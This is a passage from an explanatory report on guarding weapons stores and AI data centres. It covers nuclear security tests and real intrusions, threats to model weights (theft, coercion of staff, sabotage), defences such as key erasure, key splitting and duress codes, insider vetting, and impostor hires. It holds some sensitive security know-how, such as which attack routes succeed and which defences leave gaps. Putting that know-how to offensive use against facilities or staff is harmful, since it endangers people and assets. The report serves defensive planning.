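Even in an honest test, the guards know that an attack is coming that week. The test is good evidence of how strong the defensive plan is and how well the guards shoot and move, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone is watching the fence at night in an ordinary month. GAO's examples from routine inspections included a guard who slept for more than half an hour, an officer who falsified his patrol log, and a door in a vital area whose tamper alarms someone had disabled. Announced tests may therefore estimate the formula's neutralisation term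 fairly well but overestimate the chance of detection.

The American tests are about to become less independent. The NRC's staff proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", arguing that simulations and time-outs distort the results and that the labels had created a "win or lose" mentality (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). They also proposed letting plants write their own scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The commissioners agreed and went further, deciding that after the present three-year cycle the NRC will merely observe one exercise that the plant runs itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The change will take effect in 2028, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026).

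In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist and longtime critic of the industry, compares the new arrangement to professional wrestling. The comparison is unfair to the present system, in which the NRC still approves the scenarios, but less unfair to what will follow it. Plants already had some influence, because the industry's trade association and two power companies manage the mock attackers. The NRC's own background paper says that inspectors keep finding weaknesses that don't appear in any document, even at plants that have been tested several times before. King's paper adds that the annual report to Congress would no longer contain formal outcomes, so the results for 2025 may be among the last that outsiders can count.

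### Three stores that failed

Unlike real incidents, the mock attacks involve guards who expect trouble and attackers who follow rules. But there have been few real incidents, and governments publish little about most of them.

On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at Y-12, where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the outer wall of the storage building and hit it with hammers. The Energy Department's inspector general reported a month later that the sensors had worked. But staff were used to false alarms, and a camera that would have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The first guard to reach the activists was slow to treat them as a threat.

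Detection failed at Y-12 at the step where a person has to interpret an alarm, so the response was late. The activists weren't trying to get inside the storage building, so the delay built into it was never tested. If they had been a trained team with explosives, their chances would have depended on how long the walls held after the guards had lost most of their warning time.

Early on 8 November 2007, four armed men broke into Pelindaba, the South African research centre that holds the uranium from the country's dismantled nuclear weapons. They crossed an electrified fence, disabled some of the electronic security and reached the emergency control centre, where they shot an officer, who survived. They stayed for about 45 minutes and escaped without any nuclear material. The centre's operator said the men had technical knowledge of its security systems, which suggests inside help but doesn't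 prove it. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in January 2008 and found no evidence that the attackers had threatened the sensitive nuclear areas.

South Africa has never published a full inquiry, so the men's purpose remains unknown. They may have been burglars. Detection clearly failed at the perimeter, and the guards did not interrupt an armed group that stayed for 45 minutes, which would be enough time for seven raids in the worked example above. The barriers around the uranium may have been excellent, but the men did not try to breach them.

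The third case was much larger. In early 1997, fraudulent investment schemes collapsed in Albania and wiped out the savings of much of the population. Protests became an armed revolt, the army and police dissolved, and crowds emptied military depots across the country. Soldiers deserted their posts, and some let the looters in. Officials estimated that the country lost more than half a million small arms, along with huge quantities of ammunition and explosives. Anyone could use the stolen rifles, because they had no equivalent of the coded locks that can make a stolen nuclear weapon unusable. Many of the guns ended up with fighters in neighbouring Kosovo, and later collection campaigns recovered fewer than half of the stolen guns.

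In Albania, the response failed completely, which made detection and delay irrelevant, and everyone already knew what was happening. If guards are never going to come, the probability of interruption is zero however thick the doors are, because a crowd with unlimited time can eventually get through them.

The formula assumes that the guards will fight, which a store's managers can't verify by timing how fast they run. Guards may also steal from the store themselves. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, and they warn managers not to assume that more guards bring more security.

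### Attacks that guards repelled

Guards at Pelindaba did stop a second armed group, which tried to get in from another side of the site on the same night and fled after a guard opened fire. Both groups faced the same guard force, and the visible difference is that a guard noticed the second group at the edge of the site.

Two raids by the Irish Republican Army in 1954 make a similar pair. In June, its members drove into Gough Barracks in Armagh in the middle of the day, held up the sentry and left with several hundred weapons. One member had enlisted in the British Army and served at the barracks, so they knew the layout and the routine. In October, they tried the same thing at the barracks in Omagh. A sentry they had stabbed cried out, the garrison woke and fought, and the raiders fled empty-handed. Soldiers and police captured eight of them. The second raid failed because the alarm came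 while the raiders still had most of their work to do.

Some potential attackers may never attempt an assault. In October 2001, the Russian general responsible for guarding nuclear warheads said that terrorists had twice scouted storage sites that year. No assault is known to have followed. The guards may have deterred them, but the scouts may also have had too few people or another plan. The formula does not account for attacks that never happen.

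### Reading a short record

These cases can't yield a success rate. Even three victories out of three would prove little, because guards who win only 37 per cent of their fights will win three in a row about one time in twenty. The cases also aren't a fair sample, because attackers choose stores that look weak, officials have reasons to keep quiet about near misses, and an attempt that a sentry scares off may never appear in any public record. Camp and Williams faced the same problem in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, where the fullest public collection of nuclear insider cases they could find contained seven.

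There is no known theft of nuclear material by armed assault, but this is weaker evidence of strong defences than it seems. Thieves may have preferred an easier route, and insiders had a part in every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known.

A few cases can show how a system fails, though not how often. At Y-12 and Pelindaba the trouble began with detection, and in Albania the guards left. Attackers in these three cases didn't defeat alert guards in a fight or break into a vault before help could arrive, although those are the scenarios designers can model best. The repelled raids fit the same pattern, since somebody raised the alarm early and the guards who heard it were willing to fight. For a store that already has a reasonable door, working cameras, alarms that guards trust and dependable guards are therefore a better first purchase than a thicker door.

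## What would an armed group want from an AI data centre, and what would stop it?

An armed group might attack an AI data centre to copy the model weights, use the model while occupying the building, wreck the equipment, or force staff to hand over access. Guards may therefore find the group's aim harder to guess than they would at an arsenal. A defence that works well against one of these aims can be useless against another.

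| Aim | What the group needs | What stops it | Does destroying the encryption keys help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | The drives and their keys, or a machine with readable weights in memory | Encryption, barriers, guards | Yes, if no other key or copy is within reach |
| Use the running model | A working login and time | Cancelling logins or shutting down the machines from elsewhere | Only if the machines also stop |
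| Destroy or disable the site | A way to damage the building, its power or its cooling | Distance, barriers, guards, a second site | No |
| Coerce staff | A person with access, who may be at home | Access divided between people and places, delays, personal protection | Only if nobody can restore the keys |

An armed group that wants to question a model with its safeguards off doesn't need to move a large file, but it needs the machines to keep running. A staff member at another site who can switch them off remotely can therefore end the attack.

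Some raiders have simpler aims. RAND cites a data facility in Chicago where robbers overpowered the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, probably to sell them. It was the site's fourth break-in in two years. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. Calling the authorities would have been little use, because the army was taking over the government.

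### Destroying the keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Overwriting a large model's weights can take hours, but a typical key is only 256 bits long, and a computer can erase it in a fraction of a second. If no other copy of the key exists, raiders who steal the drives can't read the encrypted weights. An armoury has no equally fast way to make its rifles unusable during a raid.

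Erasure also makes late alarms useful. In the previous section's worked example, the slower guards protected the store in only 40 per cent of raids, although at least one alarm sounded in 99 per cent. Erasure takes seconds, so any of those alarms would leave enough time for it. If erasure then works 95 per cent of the time (another invented figure), the weights on the drives stay safe in about 94 per cent of raids (0.99 × 0.95).

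Erasing the key only works if there is no spare. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore forbids any means of recovering a lost key, even though a mistake would make the data permanently unrecoverable. Few owners would let an automatic alarm destroy their only copy of a model that cost $100 million to train. They could keep a second copy at another site under a different key, so that a false alarm would interrupt service for some hours without destroying the model. An owner without a second copy will be tempted to require a manager's approval before erasure, but raiders could then try to prevent the erasure by threatening the manager.

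The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires AI chips that handle protected weights to resist and detect tampering. It leaves the response to tampering up to the developer, and mentions erasing sensitive data as one possibility.

### What erasure leaves exposed

Chips have to work on unencrypted weights, and a public service runs day and night, so readable weights will be in the memory of many machines whenever raiders arrive. Erasing the stored encryption key won't remove them. The machines must also clear their memory or lose power, and RAND lists known techniques for recovering traces even after that. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, reduces this exposure, but vendors don't claim that their commercial versions resist physical attack.

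Destroying every key in the data centre does not protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere, such as on a laptop in someone's home. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

Raiders may also hide recording devices in the machines. RAND warns that encryption alone can't protect a machine that an attacker has handled, because such a device can capture the password or key when a legitimate user next logs in. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners planted these recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Even if nothing is missing after a raid, the owner has to inspect or replace the machines before loading weights onto them again, because a hidden device may record the new key.

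Erasure makes sabotage easier, because if an alarm at the fence shuts down the service, a group that wants it shut down only has to set off the alarm. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more attractive to a rival country as it catches up, since it no longer needs to steal the model. She adds that nobody knows whether a sabotaged developer would need days, weeks or months to recover.

The best protection against that loss is a second site that already holds the weights. However, each extra copy gives thieves another site to target, so a developer has to decide whether theft or interruption is the greater concern.

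### Threats against the people with access

Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in the rooms that hold protected systems. This hinders a single dishonest employee, but a group that storms the room captures both people at once.

Dividing a key between sites deals with this better. In the simplest method, a computer generates a random string $r$ as long as the key $k$ and stores one piece at each site:

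$s_1 = r, \qquad s_2 = k \oplus r$

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Each piece alone is random noise, but $s_1 \oplus s_2$ gives back the key $k$. Raiders who control one site and everyone in it still can't rebuild the key. More elaborate methods split the key into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it, so the owner can lose a site without losing the model.

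The raiders can still call the other site and threaten a hostage. The person who answers needs a firm rule against releasing the second piece and, ideally, no way to release it quickly. Banks fit time locks to safes and put up notices saying that staff can't open them, because a robber who believes the notice has less reason to threaten the staff. From SL4 upwards, RAND recommends a similar delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the software through which staff access the weights. A hostage-taker who needed such a change would have to keep control and stay undiscovered for at least a day.

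A silent duress alarm helps the security team discover that an employee is being coerced. The employee enters a special code that seems to work normally but alerts the team. The alarm is most useful when the violence happens elsewhere, for example when a group is holding an engineer's family and the engineer walks into work alone, looking like any other employee.

If the system locks when a hostage enters a duress code, the attackers learn that the hostage has raised the alarm, but if it obeys, they get what they came for. A waiting period that applies to everyone removes much of this problem, because the system can accept the request and do nothing for hours, as it would on an ordinary day. People may still forget a code they have never used, or decide not to risk using it, so staff need to practise with it and trust the company to put the hostage's safety first.

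### Would anyone choose a raid?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives expert estimates of how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed by each route. The scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access, such as burglary or talking one's way in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
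| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

These figures give good reason not to expect a raid. OC3 includes criminal gangs and well-resourced terrorists, and such a group has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with a bribe but at most 20 per cent with an armed break-in. The same group scores 5 for tricking staff into giving up their passwords, which it can do from another country. In a raid, police may catch the trained people involved and trace them to whoever sent them. Even the most capable states score higher for bribery than for armed break-in, and a military takeover would probably bring retaliation.

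But RAND's experts assumed an average technology company with basic security. If a developer has hardened its network and made bribery less useful, it has closed off the easier routes, and a determined group may then reconsider attacking the building. The scores also account for whether attackers would be willing to try, so some of the low figures may reflect a fear of prison that a group prepared to die doesn't share.

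A score of 1 does not mean that a raid has no chance of success. If each raid had a 10 per cent chance, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, although in practice guards would be more alert after the first. RAND also scored only the theft of weights. Bribery may be a cheaper way than a raid to copy a file, but that comparison has little bearing on a group that wants to burn down the data centre.

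Of the attacks in the table, extortion should worry a developer most. RAND's experts thought an OC3 group was as likely to succeed by extortion as by bribery. Their extortion score covers blackmail as well as threats of violence, but an armed group that wants the weights still has more to gain from threatening an engineer than from storming a data hall.

RAND's security levels don't fully reflect this. Armed break-ins score above 1 only from OC4, so measures against them start at SL4. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If she was right, most had not reached the level where measures against armed break-ins start. By the same rule, measures against extortion should start at SL3. Some SL3 measures, such as requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code, do limit what one frightened employee can hand over,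 but bodyguards and similar protection for staff appear only at SL5.

### Attacks in 2026

Recent attacks on data centres look more like sabotage and intimidation than theft. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. A company's guards can't be expected to stop a country's armed forces, so defence against such attacks depends on the host country's forces and on spare capacity somewhere safer.

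In the United States, somebody fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councillor's house in April 2026, days after the councillor had spoken in favour of a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". He was unharmed, and police called the attack isolated, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against other local officials.

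ABC Money's *The AI Backlash Is Turning Violent* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to set it on fire. The article also reports that a man and a woman fired shots outside Altman's home two days later.

The defences that matter against attacks like these are guards and cameras at home, private addresses and a quick police response, not encrypted drives or thick walls around a data hall. The people accused look much more like RAND's amateurs than its state agents, yet RAND places personal protection in its top security level. That makes some sense for RAND's purpose, which is to stop spies from extorting access to weights. A developer that also wants to keep its staff alive should introduce it at a much lower level. The councillor didn't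 work for an AI company, so no developer's security programme would have covered him.

### The building

For the building, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the American government's rules for rooms where officials handle especially sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that sound can't easily pass through. Windows are banned unless safety codes require them. The rules apply everywhere staff can reach the protected network, including a remote office in San Francisco.

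People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where the system checks their identity and sensors check that nobody has followed them in. Computers that process protected weights sit in shielded racks, because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy might be able to interpret. The shielding must cut these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Wireless devices are forbidden, so a duress alarm inside would have to be wired.

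Most of these rules are aimed at spies, though solid walls and a vestibule will also slow raiders. The rules allow guards five minutes to answer an alarm if sensitive material is lying open and 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A hall full of running servers presumably falls under the five-minute rule. As in the worked example, that response is fast enough only if the barriers beyond the first reliable alarm hold for more than five minutes.

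Developers don't have to apply every rule. Which ones they apply depends on whether they are worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of research. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how far to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of different protected areas, which matters more to a saboteur than radio shielding does. A company's own security chief certifies the building, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives any meaningful assurance.

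### What private guards may do

Private guards in the United States generally have no more right to use force than any other citizen. Most states allow deadly force only against a threat of death or serious injury, so guards usually can't shoot someone just for running off with a drive. Armed raiders will often pose such a threat, but a guard has to make that judgement in seconds and may have to defend it in court. Guards at an ordinary data centre also can't have the heavier weapons that Congress has allowed at nuclear sites. In Britain, private guards don't carry guns, and armed police protect nuclear sites.

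A data centre's guards should therefore plan mainly to raise the alarm, keep the doors shut and hold out until the police come. If the police station is far away, they will have to hold out for longer, so the owner should build stronger walls. Erasing an encryption key injures nobody, so a company can prepare to do it without waiting for the law to change.

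## Do vetting and monitoring of staff work?

RAND's experts thought bribery and extortion were more promising for criminals than an armed raid. Both methods depend on someone who already has access. An employer can vet people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards, as the US armed forces have done since the early 1960s with the people who handle nuclear weapons.

### The parts of a reliability programme

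A personnel reliability programme continually checks the health, conduct and trustworthiness of people who handle weapons or dangerous materials. Under the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official in each unit decides who is fit for nuclear weapons work.

A candidate first needs the right security clearance. Government investigators look into the candidate's past and do so again every five years. Missile crews and others with both access to the weapons and technical knowledge of them normally need Top Secret eligibility. Crane operators, who have access but not the technical knowledge, need only Secret.

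Medical staff then read the candidate's health records, and the certifying official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Candidates take drug tests and agree to let officials see their police, employment and mental health records, as well as their credit reports, since someone deep in debt may be easier to bribe. People in certain nuclear command posts can face random lie detector tests.

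After certification, the official has to observe each person frequently. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, such as stress or a new medicine.

If a doubt arises about someone, the official can suspend them from nuclear duties immediately without starting formal removal. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) gives the example of a person who seems suicidal and is waiting for a mental health assessment. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it to a year. Medical staff can sometimes recommend a suspension without giving the reason, which protects the privacy of someone who has confidentially reported being sexually assaulted.

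The Department of Energy, whose contractors build and maintain the warheads, treats immediate removal under its own programme as a sign that someone's suitability is in question, not as a finding that they are unsuitable. This matters because people are more likely to report a problem if doing so won't end their career. A union of guards at the Nevada Test Site still sued in 1992 over the order that contained the programme.

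Permanent removal is called decertification. The certifying official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the case. Some people can return. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder, for example, can apply again after treatment, a year of aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

### How many people it removes

According to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), the armed forces had permanently decertified less than 4 per cent of the people in the programme each year for several years. About 66,500 people were in it in 1990, so that is fewer than 2,700 removals a year. The reasons included drug abuse, negligence, serious criminal convictions and poor physical or mental health. At the same rate, an AI company with 2,000 employees would remove fewer than 80 people a year from sensitive work, and would have to reassign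 or dismiss them.

The removal rate doesn't measure how much theft or sabotage the programme prevented, because nobody knows what the people it removed would have done. The rate also depends on how strict the officials are. At one site, GAO looked at 54 personnel files and found six people who had used illegal drugs before joining. One had told interviewers he had smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times at high school, and the files didn't explain why officials had overlooked this. The department's draft of new rules set the limit at six times.

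Reporting by colleagues was the weakest part. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of a problem this way, and the rules at the time didn't require colleagues to report. In one Navy case, a man talked about suicide and reincarnation to fellow servicemen, who thought he was joking. He killed himself while on guard duty. In another, colleagues knew that a man carried an unauthorised handgun, drank heavily and talked of having no problem killing anyone. No supervisor in the programme heard about it before he killed three people and himself. The rules now require reporting, but people may still be unwilling to inform on their friends.

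Making checks more burdensome can also backfire. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that reviews in 2014 found the military's reliability programmes too complex, with so many intrusive inspections that units focused on passing them rather than on whether their people were reliable. The services have since simplified the rules and centralised some of the paperwork.

Employers may also skip checks that are slow or expensive. GAO's *Weaknesses in NRC's Security Clearance Program* (1989) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had waived investigative requirements for about 99 per cent of its employees, because a clearance took 10 months to a year. It had also failed to reinvestigate about half of its cleared employees. More recently, HSToday reported that the Energy Department had not implemented seven required parts of its insider threat programme, even after independent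 reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations. An AI company competing for researchers will be under at least as much pressure to let them start before the checks are finished. The armed forces sometimes allow this, but they mark the person's pass and never pair two such people under the two-person rule.

### Lessons from other people's mistakes

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan collected failures from armies, intelligence agencies, banks, nuclear sites and bodyguard units. They draw ten lessons, each a warning about something managers tend to assume or neglect. A version of the guide also appears in their 2017 book *Insider Threats*.

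The first mistaken assumption is that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. In 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would damage her claim to be secular. Two of the guards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security professionals for political reasons. But the advice here was to treat every Sikh guard as a suspect because of his religion, and an American employer who followed similar advice would probably break the law.

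Background checks do not solve the insider problem. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Checks on staff also do not protect against coercion. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland took the families of two Northern Bank managers hostage and stole £26 million. The two managers had to act together to open the vault, so the case also shows that insiders can work in groups, willingly or not.

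The third lesson is that organisations ignore even glaring warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, spent years telling colleagues and superiors that suicide bombing was justified. In 2009 he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in Texas. Every formal evaluation of him had been positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors knew that he would soon transfer to another base. The army kept detailed notes on each officer locally and destroyed them when the officer moved. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was emailing a suspected terrorist, and each thought the other was watching his messages.

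Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on a single safeguard or assuming that staff follow the rules. At a Russian institute, a sensitive radiation monitor on the way to a vault gave false alarms on Thursdays, when the building next door was processing medical isotopes. The staff switched it off every Thursday, so any thief who worked there would have known when to act. Insiders learn how security works in other ways too. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation.

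They also discuss morale. In a study they cite of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92 per cent of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. Joshua Schulte likewise stole the CIA's hacking tools after a feud and a transfer. Setting up complaint procedures that lead to action, praising good work and dealing with bullying bosses are all cheap, and worth doing even if they never stop a thief. The last two lessons are that people without malicious intent can do great damage, and that organisations should prepare to limit the harm when prevention fails.

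The guide is persuasive about how organisations fool themselves, but it doesn't test which measures work. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong and didn't compare them with organisations that had the same bad habits but lost nothing.

### The claim about nuclear thefts

The guide's best-known claim is that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan infer that the other thefts were inside jobs too, because the thieves took bulk material, such as powder, without anyone noticing that it was missing.

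This inference is reasonable but weaker than the first claim. We would expect losses to go unnoticed when an insider takes a little at a time, as Smirnov did, but also when a store has poor records and a broken fence, as some Russian stores did in the early 1990s. In 1993 a naval officer stole reactor fuel near Murmansk after entering through a hole in the fence. He had inside help, which supports the claim, but a stranger could have entered the same way.

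Most of the unexplained thefts probably involved insiders, but they shouldn't count as extra evidence of insider theft, because that inference already assumes that quiet thefts are inside jobs. Even if insiders had a part in every theft, that wouldn't show that nuclear workers are especially untrustworthy, since there might be only one thief among 100,000 employees.

### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people became infected and five died. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland. He had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

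Bunn and Sagan use the case to show that an insider can be dangerous without wanting to kill. They think Ivins probably meant to revive interest in the anthrax threat, which would have helped his vaccine research. A check for sympathy with terrorists would have found nothing.

Ivins had shown other warning signs. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and he described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails. A panel led by a psychiatrist later reviewed his medical records with a federal court's permission. It found that he had been mentally ill since before the army hired him, and that the army could have found disqualifying information before the attacks if it had looked for it. After the attacks Ivins secretly tested parts of his workplace for anthrax and bleached them, and told his managers only months later. Like Peter Williams at Trenchant, he also helped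 investigate the crime, as one of the scientists the FBI consulted about the spores.

The FBI genetically matched the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but other people also had access to it. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove this on its own. The Justice Department had other evidence against Ivins, including the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted.

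The army should have looked at the records whether or not he was guilty, because a man who talks about poisoning somebody shouldn't be working with anthrax. But if he was innocent, his strange behaviour led investigators to the wrong person. The FBI had already made that mistake with Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same institute. It pursued him for years before the government cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

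### One thief among 2,000 employees

In the computer sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, supervisors or colleagues had worried about 97 per cent of the insiders before the sabotage. The study looked only at saboteurs, so an employer can't use this figure to predict sabotage without also knowing how many honest people worry their colleagues.

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief. It buys a monitoring system that flags the thief 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest employees. The system will flag about 20 honest people (1 per cent of 1,999) and, on average, 0.9 of a thief. That makes about 21 people in all, and the chance that any one of them is the thief is

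$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 19.99} \approx 0.043$

or about 4 per cent. The system is rarely wrong about any particular honest person, but there are so many honest people that its few errors outnumber the thief. In many years a company will have no thief at all. If there is only a one in ten chance that it has one, the figure falls below half a per cent.

A flag is therefore only a reason to investigate further. If the company dismissed everyone on the list, it would dismiss about 20 innocent people and still have a 10 per cent chance of missing the thief. A second test can help a lot. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about 80 per cent of those who fail both will be thieves, although the chance of missing the thief rises to 19 per cent. In practice the errors are often related. An engineer who works late to meet a deadline may trigger one alarm for the odd hours and another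 for the large downloads. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the project leader's account of whether the engineer's work required those files.

The company can also monitor fewer people by giving fewer people access, which makes theft harder and alarms more believable. If only 50 employees can reach the protected files and one of them is the thief, the same system wrongly flags an average of one honest person every two runs, and a flagged person is the thief about 65 per cent of the time.

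Repeated monitoring adds to the burden on honest staff. If the system checks all 2,000 employees every month and its errors are independent, it will flag about 11 per cent of the honest ones at least once a year. Investigators who treat each of them as a suspect will create the resentment that Bunn and Sagan warn about, and fewer colleagues will report real concerns. Quietly checking the logs will clear most people without confronting them with an accusation. If the company has to suspend somebody's access, it can keep paying them and present the suspension as temporary, as the nuclear programmes do.

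### Vetting at AI companies

The draft SL5 Standard adapts these ideas for private companies. Thiergart and colleagues give every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most capable models and to critical systems. The *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that American government agencies similarly match the depth of vetting to the damage someone in a post could do.

| Level | Vetting | Commitments by the employee |
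|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Background disclosure form; new check every 18 months | Confidentiality; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the candidate and referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting that some actions need a second person's approval |
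| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4; new check every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Linwei Ding founded a company while he worked at Google. The limits on second jobs would have applied to him if his post had been at SenL-3 or above, but they would have helped only if he had been honest about the company or somebody had checked. The intervals between checks are also long compared with how fast an insider can act. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan began recording meetings about 14 months after he joined OpenAI. He denies the charge. The standard requires a new check whenever monitoring turns up something worrying, which is meant to fill the gaps between scheduled checks.

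Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state. They modelled their disclosure form on the one the American government uses for clearances, but a company can check the answers only against records it may lawfully see. It can't search intelligence files for signs that a foreign agency has approached a candidate. It also can't simply ask the government to clear a candidate because, as RAND explains, an applicant needs a government sponsor and a job that involves classified information. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies might need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information or a new law. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include work on personnel security.

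Government help would be most useful against spies whom the authorities already suspect. It wouldn't reliably catch other insiders, since Ames, Hanssen and Schulte all had government clearances.

The law also prevents companies from copying much of the nuclear programme. American employers generally can't ask about a candidate's health before making a job offer. They can ask between the offer and the first day if they treat everyone entering the same kind of job alike, but after that they need a reason connected with the work. A federal law of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors, though Ames's results suggest that the tests wouldn't help much. Employers need a person's written permission to get a credit report from an agency, and some states restrict its use. ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Mitigate Insider Threats* adds that a growing number of American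 states forbid questions about criminal records on the first application form. In Britain, an employer can't reject somebody for a conviction that is legally "spent" after a period of rehabilitation.

Monitoring has legal limits too. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether their programme is feasible in California, where many AI companies are based, and in Illinois, which has a strict law on fingerprints and face scans. They also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. This is a large gap because the industry recruits researchers worldwide. Companies can't close it by refusing to hire foreigners, because American law forbids most discrimination by national origin.

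### Employees under false names

An ordinary background check shows whether a named person has a clean record, but not whether the candidate is that person. North Korea has exploited this for years by having computer specialists apply for remote jobs under stolen American identities, mainly to earn money for the government. Accomplices in the United States receive the employers' laptops and keep them connected at home, so the new employee seems to be working from there. Investigators call these houses laptop farms.

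In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one of its cases, prosecutors said the conspirators had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. They also said one conspirator had accessed export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. In July a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million.

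KnowBe4, an American company that trains people in computer security, hired such a worker in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had used a stolen identity and an altered photograph to pass four video interviews and a background check. The company's security software raised an alarm when his laptop started loading malicious programs, and staff isolated the machine the same evening. They caught him quickly because he acted at once. The software would have had little to detect if he had been more patient and simply done the job.

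Other companies have caught impostors before hiring them. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken found an applicant's email address on a list of addresses linked to North Korean hackers. Its staff kept interviewing him to learn more. In the last interview they asked him to hold up his identity document and to recommend restaurants in the city where he claimed to live, and he struggled with both. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. The FBI advises employers to hire in person as much as possible, to verify identity again after the person starts work, and to look for applications that share contact details.

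For jobs with access to model weights, a company could require candidates to come to an office with original documents and collect their laptop there. These measures are cheap and would inconvenience honest applicants little. They would stop most impostors who work from abroad under someone else's name, but not a spy who applies under her own name with a genuine degree.

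## How can a store be arranged so that no one person can remove or use what it holds?

A spy who passes every security check will eventually get access to the store she wants to rob. Operators of weapons stores therefore try to arrange the work so that access alone isn't enough to remove or use anything. They make people work in pairs, put locks inside the weapons, count what they hold and try to hold less of it. An AI company can borrow some of these methods, but others are much less useful when a thief can copy what they protect.

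### Two people at a time

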